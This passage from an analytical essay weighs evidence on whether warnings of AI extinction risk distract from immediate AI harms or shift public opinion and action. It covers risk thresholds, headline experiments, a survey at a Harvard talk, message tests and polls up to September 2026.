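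Price then considers how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, but NASA engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Seven people died when *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Commercial aviation is far safer, with about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. Price offers that last figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could kill everyone.

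Researchers' median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys, 5 per cent, is 500,000 times Price's limit, and even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times the limit. Anyone who dismisses the risk therefore has to be almost certain that these estimates are wrong. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to be that certain, and calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

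One objection to this argument is that the limit depends on the choice of unit. Aviation has one serious accident in ten million flights but about three every year, and developing AI is not obviously more like a flight than like an industry. Another is that the estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues, asking it differently cut them nearly a millionfold, and a fall of that size would take 5 per cent to about one in 20 million, which is below Price's limit. Price replies, correctly, that people who manage risks often have to use rough and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a decision, but this doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

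Another objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand attention by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price accepts this in general but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That reply also depends on the estimates.

The biggest gap in the argument is that a problem can deserve some attention without deserving more of it. Price's principle sets a minimum, whereas *Nature* was complaining about how attention was divided. Settling that complaint would require estimating how much good another hour of a legislator's time would do on each problem. Price recommends working on both, which is easy if concern about one danger doesn't reduce concern about the other. *Nature* thought it did, and only evidence can show who was right.

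### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They publicly registered their predictions beforehand, which made it harder to pick out convenient results later. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

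Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separate questions about likelihood within ten years and impact. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

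The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter standard. Asterisks mark the results that met it.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
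| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point. On most measures, concern about immediate harm stayed the same or rose slightly.

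The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the stricter standard. People in that experiment rated immediate harms as less serious but also as more likely, and the fall did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The June result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall of up to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is still possible. The article's title is therefore slightly too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

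Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, though few people can really believe that human extinction would be no worse than biased software. They may have rated everything terrible near the top of the scale, in which case their ratings could not reflect the enormous differences in harm that Price's argument depends on.

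Reading five headlines once is very different from reading months of coverage. The questions also reminded everyone of the immediate harms. Someone who had read about nothing but extinction for half a year might still express concern about bias when asked, even if they never thought about it otherwise. A better test would send people different news for several weeks and then ask what worried them about AI, without listing any harms.

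Stories about extinction can also distract readers without changing their minds, because they take up space that newspapers could use to cover other AI harms, such as those from recruitment software. This probably wasn't happening on a large scale up to October 2024, since few of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues counted mentioned existential harms.

The experiments don't cover legislators or funders, and events after the editorial provide mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, much of it on present harms. But at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk.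 Nobody knows what governments and foundations would have done without the warnings.

### An evening at Harvard

An hour-long discussion might change more minds than five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk about the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

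The median's rise from 50 to 70 per cent makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and 50 and 70 are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median could not rise by less than 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people whose before and after answers Kestin and Soares could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

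People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though people at the Harvard talk were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Only 89 of the about 180 people who attended answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and some of them may have left because the talk did not convince them. Soares also had an interest in the result, since the survey was about his own talk.

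A more serious problem is that there was no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This is strong evidence that the estimates rose, but it doesn't show why. Thinking about the question for an hour, or wanting to be polite to the speaker, might also have raised them. The organisers could have created a control group by admitting a random half of the registrants and surveying the other half at the same times.

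The talk probably persuaded some people, since the arguments should have had most effect on those who had not heard them before. But few newspaper readers get an hour with an author and a chance to ask questions. In a small pilot by Wilson, people spent three minutes on educational material, which is closer to reading a news article. Afterwards, 79 per cent reported more concern about catastrophic risks from AI. This is weaker evidence than the Harvard survey, because people judge changes in their own views poorly and can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for.

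### Do warnings of extinction make people act?

People can accept a warning and still do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people usually respond this way to warnings of extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who campaign on AI safety, so they take the danger seriously. They think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead, because the safety tests and liability laws that result from such worries could also help prevent a catastrophe.

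They give three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario such as "AI 2027" feel unrealistic. Finally, people respond best to what they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

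A test like this can rank messages but can't show that any of them fails. If 30 per cent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 25 per cent after reading about extinction, extinction could rank last even though a campaign that persuaded a quarter of its readers to sign would be very successful. Participants also only predicted what would move them, and the test didn't measure what they did. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could noticeably lower its average, as a single unpopular message did for mental health.

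The explanation based on fear of death is even weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred it from research on other subjects, and their own results fit it badly. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death at least as much as AI does, yet messages about these weapons did better than those about inequality or mental health. The paper also describes a surge in Google searches after news reports linked teenagers' suicides to chatbots, which were also stories about death. In 2022, a 21-laboratory project failed to reproduce one of terror management theory's classic results.

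In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on frightening messages about other subjects and found that the messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do. A smoker who reads about lung cancer can stop smoking, but someone who reads that AI may kill everyone has no comparable step to take. The lack of something to do may explain better than fear of death why warnings of extinction produce so little action, and it would be easier for campaigners to fix.

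A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 supports the main conclusion better than the message test does. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Among those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten did not put AI in their top two. The title's "don't care" distorts the finding, because voters can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first.

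Campaigners kept trying to persuade the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups, whose donors had spent a decade trying to persuade elite institutions, were turning to social media videos. The political reaction to Jacob Coxon's post that September showed that a warning of extinction can at least influence senators.

### Polls before and after September 2026

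Polls found widespread worry about AI in the weeks after Coxon's post. Public First surveyed Americans for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, 17 per cent considered it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46 per cent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 per cent a small one and 7 per cent none. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined the first two groups and described them all as fearful, though a person can judge a risk to be moderate without fearing it. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

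Several earlier polls had asked similar questions. YouGov (2023) asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and repeated the question that November. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

| Date | Pollster or source | What people said | Share |
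|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
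| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

A newspaper could mislead readers by picking two rows and reporting that fear of extinction had jumped from 27 to 73 per cent in four months. One poll asked about likelihood and the other about concern, and it is much easier to be concerned that something could happen than to think it likely. Even the polls of October 2025 and May to June 2026, which both asked about likelihood and both came before Coxon's post, produced results 26 points apart. Wording and sampling can evidently shift the result as much as any news event might.

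Only polls that repeat a question can show change, and Our World in Data notes that such data on AI are rare. Quinnipiac asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September, a difference small enough to be chance. That share had risen by 11 percentage points in the year to March, from 44 to 55 per cent, which Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) misreported as "an 11% increase". This measure therefore barely changed during the most intense coverage AI risk had ever received, although a question about daily life might not detect a new fear of extinction.

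YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. If coverage caused the rise, it affected liberals but not conservatives. Liberals may have been reading different news, or they may have come to distrust an industry they associate with Donald Trump. The two surveys are about three years apart, so they can't show how much of the rise happened in September.

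Opinion of AI was also getting worse before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) used a survey from June. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Even with perfect polls from before and after September, researchers would therefore have to separate the effect of the coverage from a trend already under way.

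Heavy coverage does not always move opinion. Job losses were among the harms newspapers mentioned most, yet YouGov found that the share of American workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI stayed at 34 or 35 per cent from July 2023 to 2025.

Even people who work on the subject can get trends wrong. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, credits the Seismic Foundation with finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on Seismic's own survey, write that this concern held steady at around 60 per cent. One of these trends probably comes from comparing answers to different questions.

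The polls therefore can't show whether coverage changed what people believe about extinction. A survey under way on 8 September could provide better evidence, because researchers could compare people interviewed shortly before Coxon posted with people interviewed shortly after. That comparison would still combine the effect of the news with the effect of how journalists framed it. To separate the two, researchers would have to show different people differently framed reports of the same resignation and question them again weeks later.
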